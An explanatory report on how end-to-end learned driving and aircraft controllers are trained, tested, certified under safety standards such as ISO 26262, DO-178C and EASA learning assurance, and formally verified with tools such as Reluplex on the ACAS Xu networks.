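# End-to-end learned controllers in safety-critical systems: how far they can be predicted and constrained, and why engineers ship systems they do not fully understand

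## What is an end-to-end learned policy, and what does it mean to control or predict one?

An end-to-end learned controller is a neural network that turns sensor readings into actions, such as steering and braking, without a hand-written rule for each situation. Its builders choose the network's structure, supply examples or rewards, and let an optimisation procedure adjust the network's internal numbers until the outputs are good enough. Engineers call the resulting mapping from sensor readings to actions a policy. Driving is the most prominent use. Tesla and the British company Wayve develop driving software this way. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also trains its system end to end, though that system has more visible internal parts. Researchers have also tried learned policies on aircraft and on the magnets that hold the plasma in fusion experiments.

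In these safety-critical systems, a wrong action can kill people or wreck expensive machinery. Engineers in such fields expect to predict what a system will do and then show that it does so. A trained policy makes both harder, and how much harder depends on the components that connect the sensors to the brakes.

### A pedestrian steps off the kerb

Suppose a pedestrian steps off a kerb thirty metres ahead of a car, and the car brakes later than it should. An engineer later opens the log.

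If the car runs a modular system, the log follows a chain of separately built stages, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes. Sensors collect raw data, and localisation places the car on a map. Perception finds and classifies nearby objects, prediction forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds, planning picks a path, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. The engineer can check whether the perception output contains a box marked "pedestrian", with a position and a speed. If it does, she checks the forecast, which may have predicted that the pedestrian would wait at the kerb. If the forecast was right, she looks at how the planner scored its candidate paths, and may find that the penalty on hard braking was too high. If the plan was also fine, the brakes may have lagged.

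The perception stage is usually a neural network itself, and the engineer may have no idea why it missed a person. But she knows what it should have output, and she can test that stage on its own without driving the car.

Suppose the car runs a pure end-to-end policy instead. In a 2025 conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, estimated that thirty seconds of video and other inputs come to about two billion tokens (small chunks of data), which the network reduces to two, the next steering and acceleration. The log holds the camera frames, the late brake command and a vast number of intermediate values to which nobody assigned a meaning, and it need not contain a box marked "pedestrian". The network may have failed to detect the pedestrian, predicted that the pedestrian would stop, or put too much weight on a smooth ride. In the modular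 car, engineers could look for each of these faults in a different place, but a pure end-to-end policy has no separate modules to check.

Elluswamy says that engineers can also prompt the same network for extra outputs, including nearby objects, traffic lights, a 3D reconstruction of the scene and an explanation in plain language. If one of these outputs shows the pedestrian, the network contained that information somewhere, but the brake command may not have used it. Elluswamy describes everything except the control actions as auxiliary.

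### How a policy gets trained and tested

The simplest training method is imitation learning, which fits a policy to recorded expert behaviour. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, used it at the chip maker NVIDIA to build the network now known as PilotNet. They recorded about 72 hours of human driving and trained the network to minimise the average of

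(f(x) − 1/r)²

where x is a camera image, f(x) is the network's steering output and r is the turning radius the human driver chose at that moment. (They used 1/r because the radius of a straight line is infinite.) Copying good driving was not enough. Careful drivers stay in their lane, so the recordings contain few examples of getting back into one, and a car trained on them alone slowly drifts off the road. The team therefore added images from side-mounted cameras and artificially shifted views, each paired with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds.

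That drift is an early case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy encounters in use. The policy can itself cause the shift when a small error leads to an unfamiliar view, which then leads to a larger error.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by rewarding the outcomes of its own actions. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe it as the usual second phase, after imitation has produced a competent ordinary driver. Developers still have to define good driving, but they now do it by scoring outcomes. They reward wider safety margins, smoother motion and fewer human interventions, often in simulation, where they can stage a near miss as many times as they like. Nebot and Berrio Perez warn that the results depend on the reward design and the simulator's fidelity.

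A policy can be tested open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop test feeds recorded sensor data to the policy and compares its outputs with what the human driver did. The policy's outputs don't alter the recording, which Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) likens to stepping into a video replay where the surrounding traffic ignores you. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what happens next, so its errors can build up, as they would on a road. Elluswamy said that a policy's open-loop performance "might look amazing" without carrying over to how the car drives. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), this is because open-loop scores cannot measure recovery from the policy's own mistakes and can reward shortcuts, such as extrapolating the car's present motion instead of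 looking at the road.

The PilotNet team ran a simple closed-loop test in a simulator, which shifted each recorded frame to match where the network's steering would have put the car. When the car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator recorded an intervention, counted six seconds as non-autonomous and reset the position. Ten interventions in 600 seconds gave a score of 90% autonomy. On real roads in New Jersey, the team reported about 98% autonomy on a typical drive, excluding lane changes and turns onto other roads. At six seconds per intervention, 98% would mean a human taking over every five minutes. That was remarkable for 72 hours of training data, but nowhere near good enough for a driverless car.

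### What "end-to-end" covers now

PilotNet is at one end of the range of designs. It takes images from a single camera and outputs a single steering value, using about 250,000 adjustable parameters. ALVINN had steered a car on public roads in 1989 with a much smaller network. More than ten years before PilotNet, DAVE, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, drove a small radio-controlled car through a cluttered alley, but in complex surroundings it averaged about 20 metres between crashes. Bojarski and colleagues wanted PilotNet to avoid both hand-picked features, such as lane markings, and the "if, then, else" rules that engineers build on them. They noted that, as a result, nobody can cleanly separate the part of the network that extracts features from the part that steers.

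Many later systems reintroduced the features. *Planning Oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniAD, a network with separate parts that detect objects, track them, map the road, forecast motion and estimate which space will be occupied, all to support a final plan. Guan and colleagues deliberately count such designs as end-to-end. Their criterion is whether training optimises the mapping from inputs to outputs for the final driving action or plan, and a system with readable stages can meet it.

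During training, software computes a gradient, which measures how much each of the system's parameters contributed to the error in the final output, and adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. In a conventional modular system these corrections stop at the edge of each module, while in an end-to-end system they run from the driving action back to the sensor input. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo therefore calls "end-to-end" a training strategy, not an architecture.

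Waymo's own system fits that description. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), training signals pass through the whole model, but the model also outputs objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout, which engineers can check. Waymo says that "pure" end-to-end designs, by contrast, risk black-box failures. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that Waymo had found pure end-to-end systems unable to meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. Neither source gives figures for that comparison, and Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt also favour the company with the longest record. Companies' claims to have a purely end-to-end system deserve the same suspicion. Understanding AI noticed a "safety expert sub-system"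 in Wayve's own diagram of its supposedly seamless network, and wondered whether Tesla and Wayve play down their modularity because investors like the story of a clean break.

Readable intermediate outputs, such as a list of detected objects, help an engineer judge the plan only if the plan depends on them. The page for UniAD at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, presents it as a strength that the planner can produce a reasonable path even when the detection stage has missed a critical vehicle. That is good for passengers, but an engineer who hoped to judge the plan by reading the detections can't assume that the two will match.

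The newest family, vision-language-action models, takes in images and text and produces actions, often with written reasoning in between. That reasoning raises the same difficulty. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) writes a short account linking what it has detected to a driving decision, then generates a path covering about six seconds. NVIDIA, which has an interest in the results because it sells computing hardware for such models, reports 35% fewer departures from the road and 25% fewer close encounters in simulation than with a version that produced only the path. The team also used reinforcement learning to make the reasoning and the action agree, and reports a 37% improvement in consistency, which implies that the two did not always agree before.

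In the system described in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), a second network draws on the language model's stored internal values, layer by layer, to turn random noise into a sequence of accelerations and curvatures. Those values cover the images as well as the written reasoning, so the car's path can depend on things that aren't in the text. A sentence such as "slowing for pedestrian" is useful evidence about why the car slowed, but it isn't a record of the cause.

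### Why developers gave up the modules

Elluswamy, who was responsible for replacing Tesla's modular design, said the company had used it "because it was so much easier to debug". His first complaint about it was that engineers cannot write human preferences down as rules. If there is a deep puddle on a two-way road, a rule against entering the oncoming lane conflicts with a rule against driving through deep water. The right choice depends on whether anything is coming and whether the car can see far enough to know. In a post on X, which Teslarati covered in *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he called such choices "mini-trolley problems" and said that training on human data teaches the system human values. Even ordinary braking is hard to reduce to a rule, because braking too early is slow, braking too late is unpleasant, and the right point depends on speed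 and circumstances.

The other complaint was that information is lost when one module passes its results to the next. A perception stage that outputs "pedestrian, stationary, 30 metres" discards the turn of the pedestrian's head, the shift in their weight, and most of its own uncertainty. In a later talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Elluswamy showed a car waiting for the last of several chickens to cross a road, and asked whether a modular team was supposed to build a chicken-leg detector. Bojarski and colleagues had argued more generally, ten years earlier, that engineers choose intermediate goals such as lane detection partly because people can understand them, and that nothing guarantees those goals produce the best driving. On this view, removing the intermediate goals improves the driving but makes the system harder to understand, so critics and developers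 can agree on the facts and still disagree about the design.

Elluswamy also points to the scale of Tesla's data. He says its fleet generates the equivalent of 500 years of driving a day, from which software picks out the rare and interesting moments, and he describes the company as "betting on scaling" up networks, data and computation. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, an interview with the venture-capital firm, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, argues that no training set will contain every situation, so a driving system has to generalise, and that it learns to do so from varied data from many countries and vehicles. His example is a Nissan that carried journalists around Tokyo four months after Wayve first drove there. That press demonstration shows quick adaptation but is little evidence of how often the system fails, and Kendall sells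 the product. He also concedes that Wayve "can't just pump more data in" and hope the errors disappear. The architecture has to support a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use.

Kendall gives two answers to the complaint that these networks can't be interpreted, and the answers are in tension. The first is that the complaint is out of date, because engineers now have good tools for understanding the networks. The second is that it was always naive to expect to trace a complex intelligent machine's behavior to a single line of code. If the second answer is right, the tools can't be providing what the critics asked for.

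### Controlling and predicting

For a developer, controlling a policy means specifying what it should do, limiting what it may do and correcting what it did wrong.

The first difficulty in moving from modules to a learned policy is specifying what the policy should do. With imitation learning, the specification is largely the data set. Even simple instructions required an addition to the design. The same view of a junction calls for different steering depending on whether the passenger wants to go left or right, so researchers began feeding the route command to the network along with the image. Nobody has an equally simple input for telling the network to be as careful near schools as a good driver would be.

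How easily engineers can limit a learned policy depends heavily on the form of its output. Guan and colleagues observe that raw steering and throttle commands are hard to constrain, whereas software can check a planned path for collisions, comfort and whether it stays on the road. Waymo applies its separate validation layer to the planned path.

Correcting a learned policy usually means retraining it. Elluswamy's talks include an example similar to the scene at the kerb. A Tesla passed too close to a pedestrian walking a dog, and the human driver intervened. Tesla later re-created the moment in a simulator, itself a neural network, and ran a newer policy in it, which moved away from the pedestrian sooner. The reconstruction left out a stop sign from the original scene. Elluswamy called this unimportant, and he may be right for judging the sideways gap, but a stop sign changes how a car should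 approach people on foot. The replay is decent evidence that the newer policy handles this pedestrian better, but it doesn't show what else changed between the two versions, so Tesla has to keep a library of old incidents and test each new policy against them.

Predicting a policy can mean saying what it will do in a particular situation, including one nobody has tested, or saying how often it will fail over a million miles. An insurer knows roughly how many of its customers will crash this year without knowing which ones, and a fleet operator could be in the same position with its cars. Failure rates may be enough to decide whether a taxi service is safer than human drivers. But they hold only while roads, weather and software stay similar to those in the record, and an engineer can't use them to predict whether the car will brake for the next pedestrian. She can always run the network on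 a recorded scene to see what it does (if the model starts from random noise, she also has to fix the noise), so the hard part is predicting what it will do in scenes nobody has recorded.

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles, uses "controllability" to mean the ability of people, chiefly the driver, to avoid harm once a hazard has arisen. A supervised system might do well by that measure because an alert driver can take the wheel, even if its developers have little control over what the policy does. Without a driver, only the developers' control remains.

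### The argument against such controllers

The argument that end-to-end policies are unfit for safety-critical work, or at least that nobody can yet show they are fit, has four steps.

1. **No written specification.** The desired behaviour exists only in examples and rewards, so engineers have no complete statement of it to check the policy against.
2. **No proof.** Without that statement, and with billions of possible values at the input, nobody can demonstrate mathematically that the policy will act acceptably in every situation.
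3. **Too little testing.** The evidence must then come from driving and simulation, and dangerous situations are too rare and too varied for any practical amount of either to cover them.
4. **No local repair.** When a failure does appear, engineers cannot fix that behaviour alone. They retrain, and the change may spread to situations the policy used to handle well.

Developers dispute some of these steps more than others. Elluswamy's puddle example is in effect an answer to the demand for a specification, since Tesla tried writing rules and they worked less well than learning from examples. Developers have long admitted that proof is missing. Bojarski and colleagues ended their paper by calling for methods to verify the robustness of a network with 250,000 parameters, and the largest model in *Alpamayo-R1* has seven billion. Testing and repair are linked, because if every retraining can alter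 behaviour anywhere, miles driven by last month's policy are weaker evidence about this month's. The faster a developer fixes faults, the sooner its safety record goes out of date.

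## Why do the usual checks on safety-critical software not fit a trained policy?

Conventional safety-critical software also changes often, but its engineers don't have to rebuild all their safety evidence after every update. They keep records linking each hazard to the code that handles it and to the tests of that code, so when they change one part, they can look up what else to check. A trained policy has no specific code for each hazard, so its engineers can't trace the effects of a change this way.

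### From hazard to test

Carmakers follow ISO 26262 for this chain, and makers of aircraft software follow DO-178C. Under both standards, the work starts from a hazard rating. ISO 26262 assigns an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest, based on how severe the injuries could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how well a driver could avoid the harm. In aviation, the strictest design assurance level is A, where a failure could be catastrophic. A failure at level D is minor, and one at level E has no effect on safety.

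Engineers then write requirements to prevent each hazard, divide them among the parts of the system, write code to meet them and test that code. They draw the process as a V, with specifications going down the left side in increasing detail and tests coming up the right. Each level of testing checks the specification opposite it. The process also requires traceability, which means an auditor can go from any requirement to its code and tests, and from any piece of code back to the requirement that justifies it.

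Tests written from the requirements can miss code that no requirement mentions, so engineers measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests ran. If some code never ran, somebody forgot a test, forgot a requirement or wrote code that nobody asked for.

### A school bus with its stop arm out

In most US states, a driver who meets an oncoming school bus with its stop arm out must stop, unless a median divides the road. A driverless car might drive past the bus and hit a crossing child. The injury could be fatal and no driver can step in, so engineers would rate this hazard ASIL C or D, depending on how often they expect the car to meet such a bus.

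One of the resulting requirements, with an invented distance, might read: "If an oncoming school bus has its stop arm out and no median divides the road, the planner shall stop the car at least ten metres short of the bus." A programmer turns it into code:

`if stop_arm_out and not median: stop_before(bus, 10)`

Three tests cover this decision. The car must stop when the arm is out and there is no median. It must not stop for the bus when the arm is folded and there is no median, or when the arm is out and a median separates the car from the bus. Together the tests show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. DO-178C requires this kind of coverage for level A software, and ISO 26262 strongly recommends it at ASIL D.

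Suppose another programmer added an exception that ignores stop arms above 80 km/h, to reduce false alarms. All three tests run at 40 km/h, so the coverage report shows that no test reached that branch. Somebody now has to find the requirement behind the branch or delete the branch. The gap in coverage exposed behaviour that nobody had asked for, although full coverage wouldn't have proved the code correct.

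Later the company decides that the car should also slow down for the bus's flashing amber lights. Before changing anything, the engineers list every function that reads or sets the stopping point, and they retest those functions afterwards. They can explain why the code that keeps the car in its lane on a motorway isn't on the list.

### The same bus, learned from examples

To teach a pure end-to-end policy the same behaviour, engineers collect recordings of people stopping for school buses, and perhaps add a penalty in simulation for driving past one. The finished car may stop for buses very reliably. But engineers can trace the requirement only to the recordings and to tests of the whole car, because none of the network's parameters is the bus rule.

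Aviation engineers describe the same break. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write that people cannot interpret a network's weights, which limits direct links between requirements and implementation. They have little reason to exaggerate the obstacle, since their employers, Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, have an interest in getting learned functions certified. Cofer went further in an earlier talk, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), and called the traceability objectives "irrelevant". He argued that neither the neurons nor the lines of code that run them represent design choices that anyone could trace to a requirement.

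Structural coverage fails because the code that runs a neural network repeats the same multiplications, additions and fixed function whatever the camera sees. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can therefore reach 100% coverage.

Engineers could replace the old measure, which is complete after one image, with a finer one, but they would never complete it. Many networks use units that output zero until their input crosses a threshold, so each unit resembles a branch that is either on or off. A set of 100 such units allows up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, about 10³⁰, and driving networks have far more than 100 units. Some combinations can never occur, but the rest are still far too many to test.

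The learned equivalent of the 80 km/h exception can therefore go unnoticed. If children were visible on the kerb in nearly every recording, the policy may have learned to stop for the children and largely ignore the arm. It would pass any test with children in view but might drive past a bus that hid them. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a real case of such a shortcut, in which a system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. Engineers can look for a shortcut like this by altering the background and watching the output, but only if they already suspect it.

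Suppose the car then hesitates around buses in heavy rain, and the engineers add two thousand rainy clips to the training data and retrain the network. Retraining can change every parameter, including those the network uses for cyclists and motorway merges. Comparing the old and new versions produces a list of millions of changed numbers, from which the engineers can't rule out a change in any of the car's behaviour.

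Developers can run each new version of a trained policy through their whole library of simulated scenes, but this only checks behaviour that somebody thought to include. With hand-written code, engineers could analyse a change and have reason to believe that behaviour they hadn't retested had stayed the same.

### Requirements that exist only as data

Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, applied the V model to a machine-learning system and concluded that the learning software is just a framework and the training data forms the de facto requirements. The data is then safety-critical itself, and somebody has to judge whether it is complete.

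A collection of clips is harder to judge than a written requirement. A rule for a school bus that "has its stop arm out" applies to every such bus, including ones nobody has photographed. The clips cover only the buses they show and whatever the network treats as similar, and Koopman and Wagner warn that people's sense of "almost the same" does not necessarily predict a network's response.

Bezzecchi and colleagues defend the networks on this point, writing that a trained model's outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable" because it responds consistently to similar inputs. This is compatible with the criticism, and the dispute is over which inputs count as similar. For example, a network may not treat a white school bus as a school bus, even though a person easily would.

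Koopman and Wagner also found problems in other parts of the V model. The ISO 26262 scale for a driver's ability to avoid harm runs from C0 to C3, and they asked whether a car with no driver needs a C4. They also noted that some planners generate candidate paths at random, so the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next.

Nine years later the National Academies' committee, which brought together experts in machine learning and safety engineering, agreed that a learned component's specification is a set of training examples, and that it will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. The committee proposed writing requirements for the data itself. Engineers would state how many examples a component needs and along which "dimensions of variability" they must differ. For the stop arm, these might include distance, daylight, rain, the angle of the arm and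 traffic blocking the view. The engineers could plot accuracy against the amount of data to estimate how many more clips they need to reach a target. A separate team would write its own data requirements and collect its own test set. If the two teams' requirements matched, that would suggest neither had missed much.

This recovers part of the lost specification. But the list has to contain every kind of variation that matters, and the committee acknowledges that nobody can check that it does before the system is in use.

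The committee also notes that machine-learning engineers traditionally train a model to reduce its average error, while safety engineers care most about the errors that could kill someone. Suppose one clip in 10,000 shows a school bus with its stop arm out. A policy that gets every one of those clips wrong and all the others right scores 99.99%. The committee recommends giving such clips more weight in training, but somebody must first identify the situation and decide how much it matters. The committee concludes that learned components are not yet good enough for safety-critical work, because the statistics behind them give rare events too little weight.

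### Were the older systems any better?

A developer can fairly object that modular cars broke the chain long before anyone trained a car end to end. The typical architecture in the National Academies' report has eight vision components in its perception stage. In such a car, the value of `stop_arm_out` comes from a neural network, because nobody can define a stop arm in terms of pixels. The problems with coverage, shortcuts and retraining also apply to that network.

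But the modular car confines them to the detector. Engineers can require the detector to find, say, 99.9% of extended arms at 60 metres, and test it on labelled images. If it falls short, they can compensate elsewhere, for instance by making the car slow down for any bus it can't see clearly. The rule that uses the detector's output is still a line of code with its own tests, and retraining the detector doesn't change it.

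End-to-end training removes that boundary. The National Academies' process sets data requirements and an accuracy target for each learned component, but a pure end-to-end policy is a single component whose target is to drive well. A structured end-to-end system may still output "stop arm out", which engineers can score, but the link from that output to the brakes is now learned too. The planner may also act on other information, as UniAD's planner can when the detection stage misses a vehicle. Because end-to-end training also changes the detector, a score measured before retraining applies only to the old version.

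Large hand-written programs can also surprise their authors. Koopman and Wagner describe a project at Carnegie Mellon University's robotics centre that fed autonomous vehicles a mixture of valid and invalid data. The software mishandled infinite and undefined numbers, overran its memory, accepted stale data and failed when the clock jumped backwards. Koopman and Wagner report that such tests commonly find defects that extensive field testing has missed. Wagner's company, Edge Case Research, had a commercial interest in this kind of testing, but any software engineer will recognise these as ordinary programming errors. The finding is weaker evidence about software certified under DO-178C, which gets much closer scrutiny than most robot code.

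It does show that code can be readable without anyone having understood it. But readable code makes errors easier to fix once they are discovered. If a program accepts stale data, it does so at a particular place, and an engineer can find that place, correct it and list the functions that depend on it. Replacing the driving rules with a network doesn't remove these errors, because ordinary software still delivers the camera images and can deliver an old one.

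### What the newer standards accept

Standards bodies have largely accepted the criticism. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a 2021 gap analysis, explains how and why existing aviation standards cannot be relied on for AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) also wrote, in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, that breaking down requirements may not fully describe what a learned system does. The newer documents therefore call for other kinds of evidence.

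For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise when nothing is broken. A car can miss a school bus's stop arm even though its camera, computer and network all work as built. Engineers look for conditions that trigger such failures, then use analysis and scenario tests to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low, including the risk from scenarios they haven't identified. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) cautions that scenario tests give less assurance for rare cases, because data on them is scarce, and that manufacturers can tune a car to a fixed list of scenarios. It recommends that authorities keep updating and randomising the scenarios.

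ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adds guidance specific to AI. It describes properties of AI systems that engineers can use to argue that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. UL 4600 requires a safety case covering the whole autonomous product. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) developed AMLAS, a set of argument patterns for the machine-learning part.

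A safety case might claim that, everywhere it operates, the car stops for school buses with their stop arms extended. The developer would support the claim with the make-up of the training data, results on an independent test set, simulated encounters and a plan for monitoring the fleet. None of this identifies the parameters that make the car stop. A reviewer has to decide whether the evidence is good enough, and the quality of that decision depends heavily on the reviewer's skill and independence.

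Aviation's counterpart is learning assurance, which EASA has developed in a series of concept papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that it adds a second V to the first, making a W, to cover data management, training and checks on the trained model. Applicants must document how they produced each version, from the raw data to the final model, and give measurable bounds on how well it should perform on new inputs. An investigator can then trace the model to the data and training run that produced it, but can't trace a requirement to the part of the model that carries it out.

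A joint committee is turning similar ideas into an international standard, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, calls ED-324. The committee limited the first issue to models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a briefing for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). That includes imitation learning but excludes reinforcement learning. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists a separate study of reinforcement learning for June 2027. EASA (2026) has already added reinforcement learning to a proposed third issue of its concept paper, but EASA's draft rules of November 2025 leave it for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

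| Document | Status in October 2026 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | ISO published it in 2022 | Hazards from faults, which ISO 26262 covers |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Available since December 2024; ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 | ISO excludes guidance on AI-based software tools and detail on specific methods such as deep neural networks |
| UL 4600 | Third edition available since 2023 | Any required failure rate or test distance |
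| EASA learning assurance | Second issue (2024) available as provisional guidance; third issue and formal rules still proposals | EASA will not at first accept learned items at level A or B |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft; EUROCAE aims to publish by 31 December 2026, six months later than planned | Levels A and B, reinforcement learning and learning during operation |

The last two rows would rule out an aircraft equivalent of a driving policy. Cofer's talk describes two routes he thought were open to neural networks in the near term. If a failure would be minor, regulators could treat the network as a black box and only test it. If the network is small, with a few numerical inputs of known range, engineers might justify even level A through dense testing or mathematical proof. He explicitly excluded images from the second route. A network that steers from camera images on a public road fits neither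 route, because it is large and its failures are dangerous.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins deliberately chose a low-risk system for a level D trial, a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, who are free to ignore the advice. They also report that the FAA agreed on a way to show compliance. This is a precedent for certifying a neural network, but only for a low-risk one, because a bad recommendation would mostly waste fuel.

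FAA officials also object that the committee's draft standard puts too much weight on how developers built a model and too little on the model they deploy. They want applicants to state and demonstrate properties of the finished network, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. This is a sensible demand for a driving policy, because developers can keep impeccable records of data collection and training and still produce a car that ignores a school bus's stop arm.

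For now, the FAA will consider only "learned" AI, which stays fixed after deployment, and not "learning" AI, which continues to adapt. The National Academies' committee argues that any system in an open world, where new kinds of vehicle and behaviour keep appearing, must continually detect novelties, collect data and retrain. A driving company can retrain its system and still keep it fixed in use by freezing each version before release. It then has to produce new safety evidence for every version, covering even the behaviour it didn't intend to change.

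## How much can be proved mathematically about a neural controller?

A mathematical proof would reduce that work, because a computer can repeat the proof for every new version of a policy. Software that produces such proofs already exists for small neural networks. Whether it can help with a driving policy depends on the size of the network, and even more on whether anyone can write down what needs to be proved.

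### A proof small enough to do by hand

A verification query consists of a set of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs. Software tries to prove that every input in the set gives an acceptable output. It may succeed, find a counterexample (an input in the set that gives an unacceptable output), or run out of time. Ordinary testing can also find counterexamples, but it can't show that there are none, because even a single input between 0 and 1 has infinitely many possible values.

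Take a network with one input x, between 0 and 1, and one output:

y = max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, 0.5 − x)

Each "max" is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the requirement is y ≤ 0.7.

The method that needs the least computation, interval bounds, tracks only the lowest and highest values each unit can produce. Since x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the left unit outputs at most 0.5, and so does the right one. Adding these two maximums gives y ≤ 1, which is true but doesn't prove the requirement. The calculation doesn't account for the fact that both units depend on the same x and can't both reach 0.5 at once.

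Splitting the range at x = 0.5 recovers that fact. Below 0.5, the left unit outputs zero and the right one at most 0.5, and above 0.5 the reverse holds. So y never exceeds 0.5, which proves y ≤ 0.7. If the requirement had been y ≤ 0.4, the split would have led to a counterexample at x = 0, where y is 0.5.

Linear bound propagation can sometimes avoid the split. It replaces each unit with a straight line that never falls below the unit's output. In this example, x/2 works for the left unit and (1 − x)/2 for the right, and the two lines add up to 0.5 whatever x is. With many layers, the gaps between the lines and the real units build up, so the leading tools combine this method with splitting.

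### Why the cost can explode

Once the software fixes every ReLU as on or off, the network reduces to linear equations, which computers can solve quickly. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, so 300 units could produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰ separate problems. The same exponential growth makes full test coverage impractical.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that is always fast for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a benchmark whose designer turned random logic puzzles, with up to 100 true-or-false variables, into networks with a single hidden layer. Each network has a counterexample exactly when its puzzle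 has a solution, so a verifier that was always fast would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and the networks engineers care about may be easier.

### Collision avoidance in the air

The best-known example comes from aviation. After midair collisions between airliners, engineers developed the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large commercial aircraft worldwide must now carry. They wrote its alerting rules by hand.

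For its successor, ACAS X, engineers described the problem instead of writing the rules. They specified how aircraft might move, how uncertain the sensors are, and how much worse a collision is than a needless alert, and a computer worked out the best advice for each situation. The result is a very large table in which any entry can be looked up. Katz and colleagues cite a formal analysis of an ACAS X table that searched for regions where no collision can occur.

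The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, needed a table of more than two gigabytes, and engineers worried about fitting it on certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in under three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five numbers describing the distance, angle, heading and speeds of the two aircraft and scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks to use.

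Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. These could not rule out bad advice between the tested points, so Katz and colleagues built Reluplex to look for it. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, temporarily allows them to be inconsistent, and repairs the inconsistencies as it searches for a counterexample. Only after repairing a unit five times does it split the problem into two cases, one with the unit active and one with it inactive. Each split narrows the ranges of other units, and splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to fix all the others as active or inactive. Reluplex answered each of eight simple trial queries in under two minutes, while the best of five general-purpose solvers answered three within the four-hour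 limit.

They then checked ten properties that an engineer might want:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proof for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Counterexamples for 35, proof for 1 |
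| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proof for all |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proof |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| With a large vertical separation, after "weak left" the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |
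| Three other checks for consistent advice | 1 each | Proof |

The 35 counterexamples were harmless. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, and the developers decided that this was acceptable even with a distant aircraft, so the requirement was at fault. The counterexample after "weak left" was a real discrepancy between the network and the original table. It had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to remove it by retraining.

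The proofs for the property in the first row took about 110 hours of computing. In the 2025 competition, three tools each settled all 186 queries in a slightly larger version of the set, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. An engineer who retrains one of these networks can now recheck every query within six hours, whereas a year of test results would have to be discarded.

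The proofs depend on the software that produces them. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues admit that their safeguards against rounding errors don't guarantee a correct answer. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a requirement on one computer but not on another. They also included 50 queries with deliberately hidden counterexamples, so any proof a tool returned for them probably indicates a bug. One tool returned proofs for 18 of these queries and another for 12.

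### From one decision to a whole journey

A proof that a network gives the right advisory in a given situation doesn't show that an aircraft following its advice will avoid a collision. Each advisory changes the aircraft's course, which changes the network's next input. Katz and colleagues therefore suggested combining their method with the analysis of the ACAS X table.

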